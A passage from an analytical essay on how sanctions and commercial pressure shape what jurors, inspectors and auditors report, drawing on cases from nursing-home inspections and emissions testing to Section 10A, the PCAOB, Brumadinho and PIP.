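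The American Revolution provided a second test. Britain could no longer send convicts to its American colonies after 1776, and the share of sentences that imposed transportation fell from about 75% to zero as judges used prison instead. For non-capital offences, conviction had been 8% less likely while transportation was available. The American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), puts the change at about 5 percentage points. Verdicts on capital offences did not change. When transportation resumed, this time to Australia, convictions fell again, but by too little to rule out chance. Almost every offence had been eligible for transportation, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson had no comparison group, and the war may have affected verdicts in other ways.

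Jurors had no client and earned nothing from the defendant whichever way they decided, so their reluctance to convict shows an effect of severity without commercial pressure. They sat for one to three weeks and heard many cases, in trials that averaged about eight minutes. For violent crimes, abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men, so the penalty had made juries more reluctant to convict women than men.

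Jurors also differ from auditors because nobody punished them for acquitting the guilty. Death is an extreme penalty, and Hjalmarsson asked whether lesser sentences would have the same effect today. One answer comes from American "three strikes" laws, which impose much longer sentences on repeat offenders. Hjalmarsson cited a study by David Bjerk, who found that prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when such a law bound them. Prosecutors deal with these penalties every day as professionals, and they too chose a lesser charge when the heavier one triggered an automatic sentence.

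### Nursing homes and the automatic sanction

Inspections of US nursing homes are a closer parallel to an audit. States carry them out under contract with CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes. A team of nurses and other specialists visits each home at least every 15 months and grades each failing from A to L, according to how badly it hurt or endangered residents and how many it affected. Grades G to L mean residents suffered harm or were in immediate danger. The home can then face fines, a stop on payments for new residents or expulsion from the federal programmes.

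In 1999 the government planned to make these sanctions more automatic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that year in *Nursing Homes* that many more homes would face immediate sanctions, with no grace period to correct the problem. From January 2000, states had to refer a home for immediate sanction if it received a G or worse on two successive inspections. Inspectors recorded about 10,000 G-level failings in 1999 and 7,700 in 2000. In a 2009 report, also titled *Nursing Homes*, GAO took the drop as a sign that some states may have avoided citations that would lead to enforcement.

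If avoidance explained the whole 23% drop, sanctions would have had to become about 30% harsher on average to keep the expected penalty unchanged. They may not have become that much harsher in practice. GAO's *Nursing Homes* of 2007 examined homes with a history of harming residents and found that relatively few had received two successive G citations, and that "immediate" sanctions were often delayed. GAO recommended that CMS shorten the delay and prevent homes that repeatedly harmed residents from escaping sanctions. A harsh rule that is enforced late can reduce the information the authority receives without deterring homes much.

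Care may also have improved. GAO's 2003 report *Nursing Home Quality* found that the share of homes cited for actual harm or worse had fallen from 29% to 20%. Federal teams re-inspect some homes after the state has visited, and their findings had moved closer to the states'. GAO concluded that the decline in serious problems was "potentially real". Inspection results appeared to become more accurate as the sanction got tougher, the opposite of what we would expect if tougher sanctions led inspectors to suppress violations.

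GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) found that disagreements between federal and state inspectors increased again from 2002 to 2004, although they were still less common than in 1998. In five large states where serious citations had dropped significantly, between 8% and 33% of federal re-inspections found serious failings that state inspectors had missed, so some of the drop in citations did not reflect a real drop in failings. The sanction policy began everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and these figures cannot separate its effect from other changes after 1999.

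### Why inspectors understated

GAO's 2009 report is more useful on causes. GAO sent questionnaires to every eligible inspector and state director, and 2,340 inspectors (61%) and 50 directors (98%) responded. It could not use replies from Pennsylvania, whose agency had told its inspectors not to respond.

The most common complaints were about inspection methods, staffing and the definition of actual harm, not penalties. Of the inspectors, 46% said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, led them to miss or misclassify failings. Nearly three-quarters of directors reported frequent staff shortages, and 44% said the confusing definition of actual harm contributed to understatement. One director did not know whether dehydration that a hospital had reversed counted as actual harm.

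About 20% of inspectors said that their state had some practice of not citing failings, and in five states more than 40% did. About 12% said that homes could correct a failing without being cited, 9% that inspectors were not to cite certain failings, and fewer than 8% that they were not to go above a certain grade. Only four directors admitted to any such practice. GAO treated these as isolated problems, but the inspectors' reports came disproportionately from a few states, which makes them more believable.

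GAO suggested that workload might lead a state to cap the grades. A serious citation commits the agency to a return visit and often to a dispute with the home, and more than half of the directors lacked the staff for return visits. In one of the two states where inspectors most often reported a cap, 54% of inspectors said workload influenced what they cited. Workload can thus give an inspector a reason to soften a finding, apart from pity or money. A paid auditor may have the same reason if a damaging finding brings weeks of correspondence that the audit fee doesn't cover.

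Supervisors added to the effect. Findings in the most dangerous grades, J to L, went through about three rounds of review on average, and those in grades D to F about two. Most of the states that GAO interviewed used these reviews to check that the evidence was strong enough, and few used them to look for findings that were too mild. Serious findings had to meet a higher standard of proof, as in the models of doubtful evidence, but here office procedure set the standard. More than half of inspectors said that supervisors at least sometimes removed a citation. One director said that inspectors who are overruled may stop citing similar failings because they read the decision as an instruction.

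Every state applied the same federal sanctions, but the rate of missed failings varied widely. From 2002 to 2007, federal re-inspections found no missed serious failings in seven states, while in nine others at least a quarter of re-inspections found one. The national figure was about 15%. Most of the seven are small states where federal teams re-inspected few homes, so some of the zeros may be due to chance. But GAO also found that only 5% of inspectors in the seven states said supervisors frequently removed or changed their citations, against 13% elsewhere. In the nine states with the most missed failings, 29% of inspectors thought their initial training was insufficient for grading, against 16% in the ten states with the fewest. These differences suggest that a state's training and management of inspectors affected how many failings they missed, even under the same sanctions.

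Inspectors missed lesser failings too, and more often. About 70% of re-inspections found at least one missed problem in grades D to F, which carry lighter consequences. If inspectors missed problems mainly because they feared triggering sanctions, they should have missed serious failings most often. The pattern fits overwork better than leniency, though the comparison is imperfect because a home probably has more minor failings to miss.

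State inspectors are more independent than paid auditors because they receive no fee from the homes, but less independent than jurors because they face some outside pressure. Directors in seven states said pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections, and in four states more than 40% of inspectors said the process for settling disputes favoured the homes.

### Emissions tests, where the customer can leave

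In vehicle testing, unlike in jury trials, the penalty for the client is small and the commercial pressure is strong. New York State licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test cars for faults that increase pollution. The driver chooses the station and pays a fee set by the state, which at the time was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A car that fails needs repairs and a retest, but the driver can get a one-year exemption after spending more than $450 on unsuccessful repairs.

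*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Losing these customers reduces a station's profit because stations also sell repairs. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. An honest failure therefore cost a station, on average, no more than about $120 a year in lost profit. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

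Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Bennett and colleagues then tested whether competition was the cause. Competitors made no such difference at the 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars and utility vans, and so had no customers to lose. They also had no effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched stations. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made cheating easier, and almost vanished in newer ones. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones.

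In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, with at least one at every station, and punished dishonest stations by revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. That is about 1.5% of the stations in the data. A station could reasonably choose leniency if it weighed the small risk of losing its licence against the small but steady loss of customers that strictness would bring.

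Stricter rules can also change what testers report. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* studied a tightening of emissions limits and found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately afterwards. Owners are unlikely to have repaired all of these vehicles in time, so testers probably passed many that should have failed.

### One competitor in Chile

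Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect of competition in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market and awards the concessions by tender. About half of the markets have a single firm. The government brought more firms into 13 markets between 2013 and 2024, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. The study covers more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles before and after these changes.

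When a competitor arrived, the chance that a vehicle passed at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm rejected about half as many polluting vehicles. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, as if firms were building a reputation for leniency. Air pollution near the affected stations rose by about 20%. Road accidents did not increase, perhaps because drivers who learned of a fault repaired it later or drove more carefully.

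Barahona and colleagues think the New York estimates were small because competition there was already intense. Most of the damage from competition comes with the first competitor. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found virtually no effect.

The penalties did not change when the competitor arrived. Drivers faced the same consequences for a failed test, and a firm caught passing bad cars could still lose its concession. Yet one competitor halved the number of emissions failures, while the death penalty had reduced London convictions for violent and sex offences by roughly a quarter. Jurors and garages are too different for a precise comparison, but a client who can go elsewhere seems to be at least as strong an influence as an extreme penalty.

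Chile's experience also suggests limits to what harsher sanctions on auditors can achieve. Barahona and colleagues accept that a large enough sanction would in theory keep firms honest, but they doubt that a government could credibly threaten anything worse than loss of the concession. They add that enforcement was already intensive, and that it works less well when every firm is lenient because none stands out. They propose giving each market to a single firm, or assigning drivers to stations and charging those who want to switch. Service might suffer, but the only sign that competition had improved it was a 26% fall in inspection times, which could equally mean that inspections were less careful.

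In factory audits for international brands, a bad report can lead the factory to lose a major customer and the auditor to lose a contract. These two pressures occur separately in the court and garage cases. Short and Toffel's review attributed leniency among factory auditors mainly to the commercial pressure on them. A test of the penalty's effect alone would compare the same auditors' reports for a brand that drops a supplier at the first serious finding and for one that gives the supplier time to correct it.

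## Financial auditing: duties to report and auditor liability

Listed companies in the United States have published audited accounts since the 1930s, and each company pays its own auditor. To offset the commercial pressure this puts on auditors, the law requires them to report some violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they may owe damages to investors if they approve false accounts.

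### Section 10A step by step

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor comes across information that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", even if the act does not affect the accounts. The auditor must decide whether an illegal act is likely and, if so, consider how it could affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must also tell management and make sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows.

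The auditor has to go further only if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that failure would justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report. The auditor then reports its conclusions to the board of directors, which has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, whether or not it resigns.

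These rules encourage auditors to report by barring private lawsuits over what they say in a report to the SEC, even if it is mistaken, and by letting the SEC fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. They do not stop the client from hiring a different auditor the following year.

Under Section 10A, the duty also depends on the size of the sanction the client faces, because the auditor must include possible fines, penalties and damages when assessing the violation's effect on the accounts. A $200,000 fine would hardly matter to a company that earns $100 million a year, but a $20 million fine probably would. A harsher sanction can therefore turn a violation that the auditor could leave with the audit committee into one that must be reported to the SEC. It also gives the board more reason to remedy the violation, and if the board does so, this duty to tell the SEC never arises.

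### Fewer than ten reports a year

Auditors and boards have seldom used the procedure. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 reports from the start of the requirement in 1996 to May 2003. The SEC investigated all of them. By then it had brought actions against eight of the companies, closed 11 cases without formal action, and still had ten investigations open. More recently, the SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day Notice* put the number at fewer than ten a year, too few to count as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork rules.

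The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told GAO that the most likely reason for the low number of reports was that managers and directors usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. This is plausible because the procedure gives them a strong reason to do so. But the profession would offer the same explanation if auditors were withholding reports, and the number of reports doesn't show which explanation is right because nobody knows how many violations met the conditions for a report.

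GAO also reported that the SEC processed about 600 enforcement cases in its latest fiscal year, and that 23% of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Section 10A reports were arriving at a rate of about seven a year, so even if every report had started a case, they would account for only about one in twenty of the accounting and auditing cases. In many of the other cases, the auditor may have been unaware of the violation or partly responsible for it.

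A report can cost the client a great deal before the SEC decides anything. An investigation alone can lower the share price or prompt shareholder lawsuits, according to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms*. The reports are confidential, which limits the damage. GAO also noted that the SEC closed some cases because the company was tiny, no longer publicly traded or out of business. Auditors risk few future fees by reporting such clients, so some of the 29 reports may have been easy to make.

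The SEC brought its first actions against auditors for failing to report in October 2000, and had brought seven by May 2003. It had settled six of them, five with auditors accepting suspensions of one to ten years and one with fines. The SEC also looks for missing reports by reading the notices that companies must file when they change auditors, about 2,800 of them in fiscal 2002. These notices must disclose recent disagreements with the departing auditor, so a client that dismisses an auditor over a violation has to either disclose the dispute or break another rule.

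### Bank auditors report sooner

European bank auditors have a broader duty. The European Union introduced it in 1995, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden fraud and losses for years. Article 63 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive now requires an auditor to promptly tell the bank's supervisor about any fact that may be a material breach of banking law, threaten the bank's ability to keep operating or lead the auditor to qualify the accounts. The auditor informs the bank's management body at the same time unless there are compelling reasons not to. An auditor who reports in good faith does not breach any duty of confidentiality and is not liable for reporting.

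A European bank auditor must report a problem even if the bank has promised to correct it, while an American auditor must first wait to see whether the company does so. A mistaken report is also less risky for the bank auditor, because the supervisor deals with the bank all the time and can ask questions, order a further review or demand more capital before it considers withdrawing a licence. The doubtful-evidence models predict that auditors will report weaker suspicions under those conditions.

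A duty to report applies only to what the auditor has found. Wirecard, a German payments company that owned a bank, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it claimed to hold turned out to be missing. Its auditor, EY, which had approved its accounts for years, said management had deceived it. The head of a special audit by KPMG, a rival firm, told a parliamentary inquiry that his team had used ordinary auditing methods, such as getting confirmations from third parties.

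### Warnings that a company may fail

Section 10A also requires auditors to evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the coming fiscal year. If the doubt remains, the auditor says so in its report, in a *going-concern opinion*. The company may have broken no rule, but the auditor is still reporting bad news about a paying client, and lenders and suppliers impose the penalty instead of a regulator. Some loan agreements treat the opinion as a default, and suppliers may start to demand cash.

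An auditor might hesitate to issue a going-concern warning if the warning itself could ruin the company. This effect is easier to study than hidden violations because bankruptcies are public. *The Auditor's Going-Concern Disclosure as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Louwers, Messina and Richard, 1999) followed distressed companies over time and found no evidence that the warning hastened their failure. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) tried to separate auditors' skill at predicting bankruptcy from any effect of the warning. It found that the warning made bankruptcy more likely, but only by roughly one percentage point on average.

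*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), a review of the research, reported that 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. Auditors may have kept quiet, or many of the companies may have failed suddenly. The review also found that 80% to 90% of companies that received a warning had not failed a year later.

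The second figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors are timid. If only 20% of warned companies fail, then auditors are willing to warn when they think the chance of failure is 20% or less, and the threshold formula from the doubtful-evidence model implies that they treat a missed failure as at least four times as bad as a needless warning. If only 10% fail, the ratio is at least nine. The calculation assumes that auditors judge the odds accurately, and it overstates their boldness somewhat, because "substantial doubt" is not a forecast of bankruptcy and some companies survive by merging or raising money. Even so, auditors often give this warning to clients it could hurt.

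The effect of commercial pressure is less clear. Studies have generally found that companies are more likely to change auditors after a warning. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined more than a thousand distressed American companies and found that auditors who earned higher fees from a client were no less likely to issue a warning. They thought the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

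### The case for making auditors liable

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) sets out when the law should hold an outsider responsible for a client's wrongdoing. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer alone. The outsider must lack sufficient reasons of its own to prevent the misconduct, must be able to prevent it even if the wrongdoer objects or could hire someone else, and must be able to detect it at reasonable cost. Auditors are well placed to prevent misconduct because a company cannot sell shares to the public without audited accounts, and an auditor can refuse to approve them. They are less able to prevent it if the company can find a more obliging auditor.

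In Kraakman's account, a gatekeeper only has to withhold its cooperation. Section 10A also requires auditors to report the client, which probably ends the relationship.

Under strict liability, an auditor pays for a client's fraud however carefully it worked. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) showed that the effect of this rule depends on whether the gatekeeper can tell its clients apart. Suppose an auditor has 95 honest clients and five fraudulent ones, and each fraud will cost it $2 million. If it cannot identify the fraudulent clients, it must add $100,000 to every fee to cover its losses. The fraudulent clients, who might gain $1 million each, will pay the surcharge, but some honest companies will decide that a stock market listing is no longer worth the cost. If 45 of them leave, the surcharge for the remaining 55 clients rises to about $182,000, which may drive out still more.

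If the auditor can identify risky clients, it can charge them the full $2 million or refuse them. Strict liability then deters fraud without burdening anyone else, although a risky but honest company may be unable to find an auditor. Liability for negligence avoids most of the surcharge because a careful auditor owes nothing, but courts then have to decide what careful work is.

Liability also cannot exceed what the auditor can pay. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models an auditor that either meets the official standard, which protects it from lawsuits, or does a cheaper audit and risks being sued. *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2017) explains that if the standard becomes too demanding, the auditor stops trying to meet it and does less work than before.

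An auditor cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, which limits how much liability deters substandard audits. For example, if an auditor worth $2 million faces a 10% chance of a successful lawsuit after a substandard audit, its expected liability is $200,000, whether investors lose $5 million or $500 million. It will spend an extra $150,000 to meet the standard, but not an extra $250,000. An auditor worth $50 million would spend either amount, because its expected liability would be at least $500,000.

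Gao and Zhang studied a different drawback of strict standards. In their model, a tighter standard forces careless auditors to do more, but it also makes skilled judgement less valuable, so auditors invest less in acquiring it. When the audit task is complex, this can lead to higher fees and worse audits in the long run. They concluded that standards should be higher where legal liability is weak and lower where the work is complex.

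*Corporate Fraud, Governance and Auditing* (Pagano and Immordino, 2008) examines managers who want to keep expanding an unprofitable company and will bribe an auditor to hide the losses. Heavier sanctions on disloyal auditors widen the range of cases in which shareholders can trust an audit. But if managers can extract enough for themselves, they will bribe the auditor anyway, and the audit is hardly worth buying.

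### When liability rose and fell

The 1995 law that created Section 10A also reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits. Previously, an auditor could have to pay investors' entire losses if the company was bankrupt. Under the new law, a defendant that had not knowingly broken the rules generally owed only its own share. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, compared audit reports on companies that later went bankrupt and found that the reports were less likely to include a warning after the law changed. The economy was also unusually strong in those years, which may have made auditors more optimistic.

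Pressure on auditors returned after Enron, an energy trader whose accounts had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 distressed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and 2003, and found that auditors were more likely to have warned about those that failed after Enron. Feldmann and Read (2010), in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron*, found that warnings fell back to roughly their earlier level within a few years, although the tougher laws of 2002 were still in force. The scandal seems to have frightened auditors more than the new laws did.

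Comparing American states gives cleaner evidence because their different liability rules apply in the same years. Some states let many lenders and investors sue a negligent auditor, while others allow almost nobody but the client to do so. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to distressed companies in states with broader liability.

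Protecting auditors' personal wealth seems to have done less harm than Dye's model would suggest, at least in Britain. Large British audit firms changed from unlimited-liability partnerships to a form that protects partners' personal assets. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, found no sign that audits became worse. In China, however, Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, found that auditors in partnerships were more willing to qualify a client's accounts than those in limited companies. The British firms still had large assets and valuable reputations to lose, so putting partners' personal assets at risk as well may have added little incentive.

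These studies all examine sanctions on auditors. Together with the models, they support the view that auditors report more bad news when they face worse consequences for staying silent. They do not show what happens when sanctions on clients rise and sanctions on auditors stay the same.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest audit firms, of obstructing justice by shredding documents related to its audit of Enron. The SEC does not let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen agreed to surrender its licences that August, as Pagano and Immordino recount. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and staff.

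Closing an audit firm is an all-or-nothing sanction. It should frighten the remaining firms, and it may have contributed to the burst of warnings after Enron. But when Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, closed, much of the punishment fell on people who had nothing to do with Enron, and the firm's expertise moved to its competitors. Three of the four remaining large firms hired most of Andersen's partners and employees, and Grant Thornton, a smaller competitor, hired 60 partners and 500 staff. Many partners lost their investment in the firm but continued their careers.

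The collapse also made another one less likely. By 2003 the Big Four, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited about 78% of American public companies, which accounted for 99% of public-company sales. Independence rules narrow the choice further. Section 10A bars an auditor from designing a client's financial information systems or valuing its assets, so a multinational that buys these services from two of the four can choose only between the other two, one of which is probably its current auditor. If one of the four closed, some large companies might have no eligible auditor of sufficient size.

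Prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted selling unlawful tax shelters. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and changes to the business, and KPMG survived. An audit firm that watched both cases could reasonably conclude that the government would no longer risk destroying one of the Big Four.

That belief weakens the auditor sanction just as a court's discretion weakened the death penalty. Suppose closure would cost a firm $10 billion, but the firm sees only a 5% chance that the authority would impose it after a serious offence. The expected loss is then $500 million, the same as from a certain fine of that amount. In a concentrated market, suspending the responsible partners or barring a firm from taking new clients for a year may deter better than closure, because the authority could realistically impose either penalty.

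### Lighter oversight in 2025 and 2026

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select audits and check the auditor's work, much as the engineering colleges checked pollution readings in Gujarat. Inspections affect an auditor's chance of exposure, and the board's fines are part of the auditor sanction.

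Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* recorded a sharp drop in 2025:

| PCAOB enforcement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 51 | 37 |
| Actions over the conduct of audits | 40 | 33 |
| Fines in those audit actions | $35.5 million | $17.6 million |
| Largest fine on a firm | $25 million | $3 million |
| Median fine on a firm | $60,000 | $175,000 |

The typical fine on a firm rose, but the largest ones disappeared. The board completed 28 of the year's 33 audit actions before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Fines imposed during her three and a half years as chair make up 76% of all the fines the board has imposed over audits since its creation. The comparison with 2024 therefore uses an exceptional period as its baseline, and the 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024.

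The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the PCAOB, 9% less than the year before, with $6 million cut from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control and review individual audits mainly to corroborate what they find there. He said some of these audit reviews would continue and would be less predictable under the new approach. A system review could catch a firm that routinely neglects its work, but it seems less likely to catch one partner who left a finding out for one client.

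The board has also eased its main standard on quality control. Its proposal would no longer require the largest audit firms to have an outside function oversee their quality control. The board adopted amendments in September 2026, effective December 15, that it said would cut compliance costs without compromising investor protection (PCAOB, 2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on inspectors to overlook problems at the largest firms, though this remains a suspicion. In November the board reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, including one for global network firms (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

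Auditors' duties to look for illegal acts have not changed, though the PCAOB tried to expand them. In 2023 it proposed that auditors do more to identify and communicate a client's possible violations of laws and regulations. Audit firms resisted, and the Center for Audit Quality and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce organised a letter-writing campaign (Accounting Today, *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year*). The board put the proposal aside in November 2024 (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). In June 2026 it asked for comments on reviving the project (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists the project at the planning stage, along with revisions to the going-concern standard. One aim of the project is to bring the board's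 rules on illegal acts into line with Section 10A.

The effects of weaker inspections and smaller fines multiply. In the earlier lost-business example, silence had an expected cost of $200,000, and the auditor reported violations with fines of up to $1 million. If the auditor's chance of exposure and its loss if exposed both fell by half, the expected cost would fall to $50,000, and the auditor would not report even the violation with a $100,000 fine. The recent changes should have a smaller effect, because investors can still sue and the board's fines are only part of what an auditor stands to lose.

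## Disasters that followed a clean certificate

When an audited company causes a disaster, prosecutors can seize the auditor's e-mails and learn what it knew when it wrote a clean report. The fullest such record concerns a dam at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, which held waste from an iron-ore mine owned by Vale, a large mining company. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting the unborn children of two victims. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified that the dam was stable.

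### A safety factor of 1.09

Twice a year, Brazilian mine owners must declare to the National Mining Agency whether each dam is stable. An outside auditor signs the declaration along with the owner. It is either positive or negative, and operations must stop without a positive one, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, the forces holding it up divided by the forces pushing it towards collapse, and a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. The main danger at Brumadinho was liquefaction, in which waterlogged material that has behaved like a solid starts to flow. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for this danger, assuming that the load changes faster than water can drain away, so that water pressure forces the grains apart.

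CGU's *Relatório Final*, the Brazilian federal comptroller's report on two TÜV SÜD subsidiaries, gives required or recommended minimum safety factors of 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the circumstances. Vale's internal target was 1.3, which would have required holding forces about 19% stronger than those the engineers found. TÜV SÜD replied that no rule made 1.3 compulsory, that the Brazilian standard let the engineer choose the minimum for liquefaction, and that 1.09 was enough for a dam no longer in use. TÜV SÜD issued positive declarations in June and September 2018.

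### What the engineers feared

In a May 2018 e-mail that investigators later made public, TÜV SÜD engineer Makoto Namba told colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of a safety factor of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign, which would immediately halt all work at the mine. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway.

The victims' lawyers cite other messages from that month in which staff worried about losing Vale contracts if they refused to certify some of its structures, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that Vale executives pressed Namba to sign "or risk losing the contract", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*. TÜV SÜD told CGU that the messages were technical discussions about Vale's 1.3 target and that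 its engineers never changed their results to please the client.

The engineers had recently seen two other consultants lose out on work with Vale. Vale had replaced Tractebel, the previous auditor, with TÜV SÜD for the June declaration. It had also passed over Potamos, TÜV SÜD's partner in an earlier study, when awarding a further contract on the dam. CGU counted both decisions as evidence of fraud. TÜV SÜD called them ordinary business, saying that Potamos had been too expensive and that Tractebel had merely copied older results, while TÜV SÜD had reached lower safety factors than its predecessors.

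The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards. A summary in NYU's collection of SEC documents includes the charge that Vale removed auditors who threatened its ability to obtain declarations. Vale settled the case for $55.9 million in 2023. The settlement concerned what Vale told investors and did not decide whether TÜV SÜD had lied.

A false declaration also made exposure less likely. The mining agency uses the declarations to rank dams for inspection, so declaring a dam stable moves it down the list. In the bargaining models the chance of exposure is fixed, but at Brumadinho it depended partly on the auditor's report. An official inspection two months before the collapse raised no safety concerns, which TÜV SÜD cites in its defence.

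### The cases against TÜV SÜD in December 2026

No criminal court has yet decided whether the engineers knowingly signed a false declaration. In Brazil, the defendants are Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals, who are charged with aggravated homicide. Hearings began in February 2026, and 76 sessions are planned up to May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). In June the Superior Court of Justice unanimously refused to end the cases against three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that the defence relied on a federal police report blaming the collapse on drilling with injected water. The court left the dispute over the cause for the trial.

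The administrative case has gone further. CGU's investigators found that both subsidiaries had sent fraudulent information to the mining agency, and said that TÜV SÜD benefited by keeping a good relationship with Vale. They did not consider whether the declarations contributed to the deaths. When the company asked for reconsideration, CGU's *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024) again concluded that both subsidiaries should be held responsible. A court has also barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in Brazil.

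In Germany, about 1,500 claimants are seeking more than €600 million from the parent company. A Munich court, applying Brazilian law, began hearing engineers on 2 December 2026. It has scheduled another session for 10 December and is not expected to rule before 2027. Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reported that one Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with the German colleague whose role is in dispute. The parent company says that it took no part in issuing the declarations, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed them, and that they complied with Brazilian rules.

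Munich prosecutors have been investigating since 2019 without bringing charges. The time limit expires in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the original complaint.

### Breast implants that nobody tested

At Brumadinho, the auditor, TÜV SÜD, signed the certificate despite having the damaging figure. TÜV Rheinland, a separate German company, never found the violation at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants.

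European law at the time required an outside certifier to approve the manufacturer's quality system and design file and to inspect the system periodically. The certifier could also make surprise visits and have products tested, but the law did not routinely require either. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and it never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on an implant. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits, and French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. Comparing purchases of approved gel with the number of implants sold would probably have exposed it sooner.

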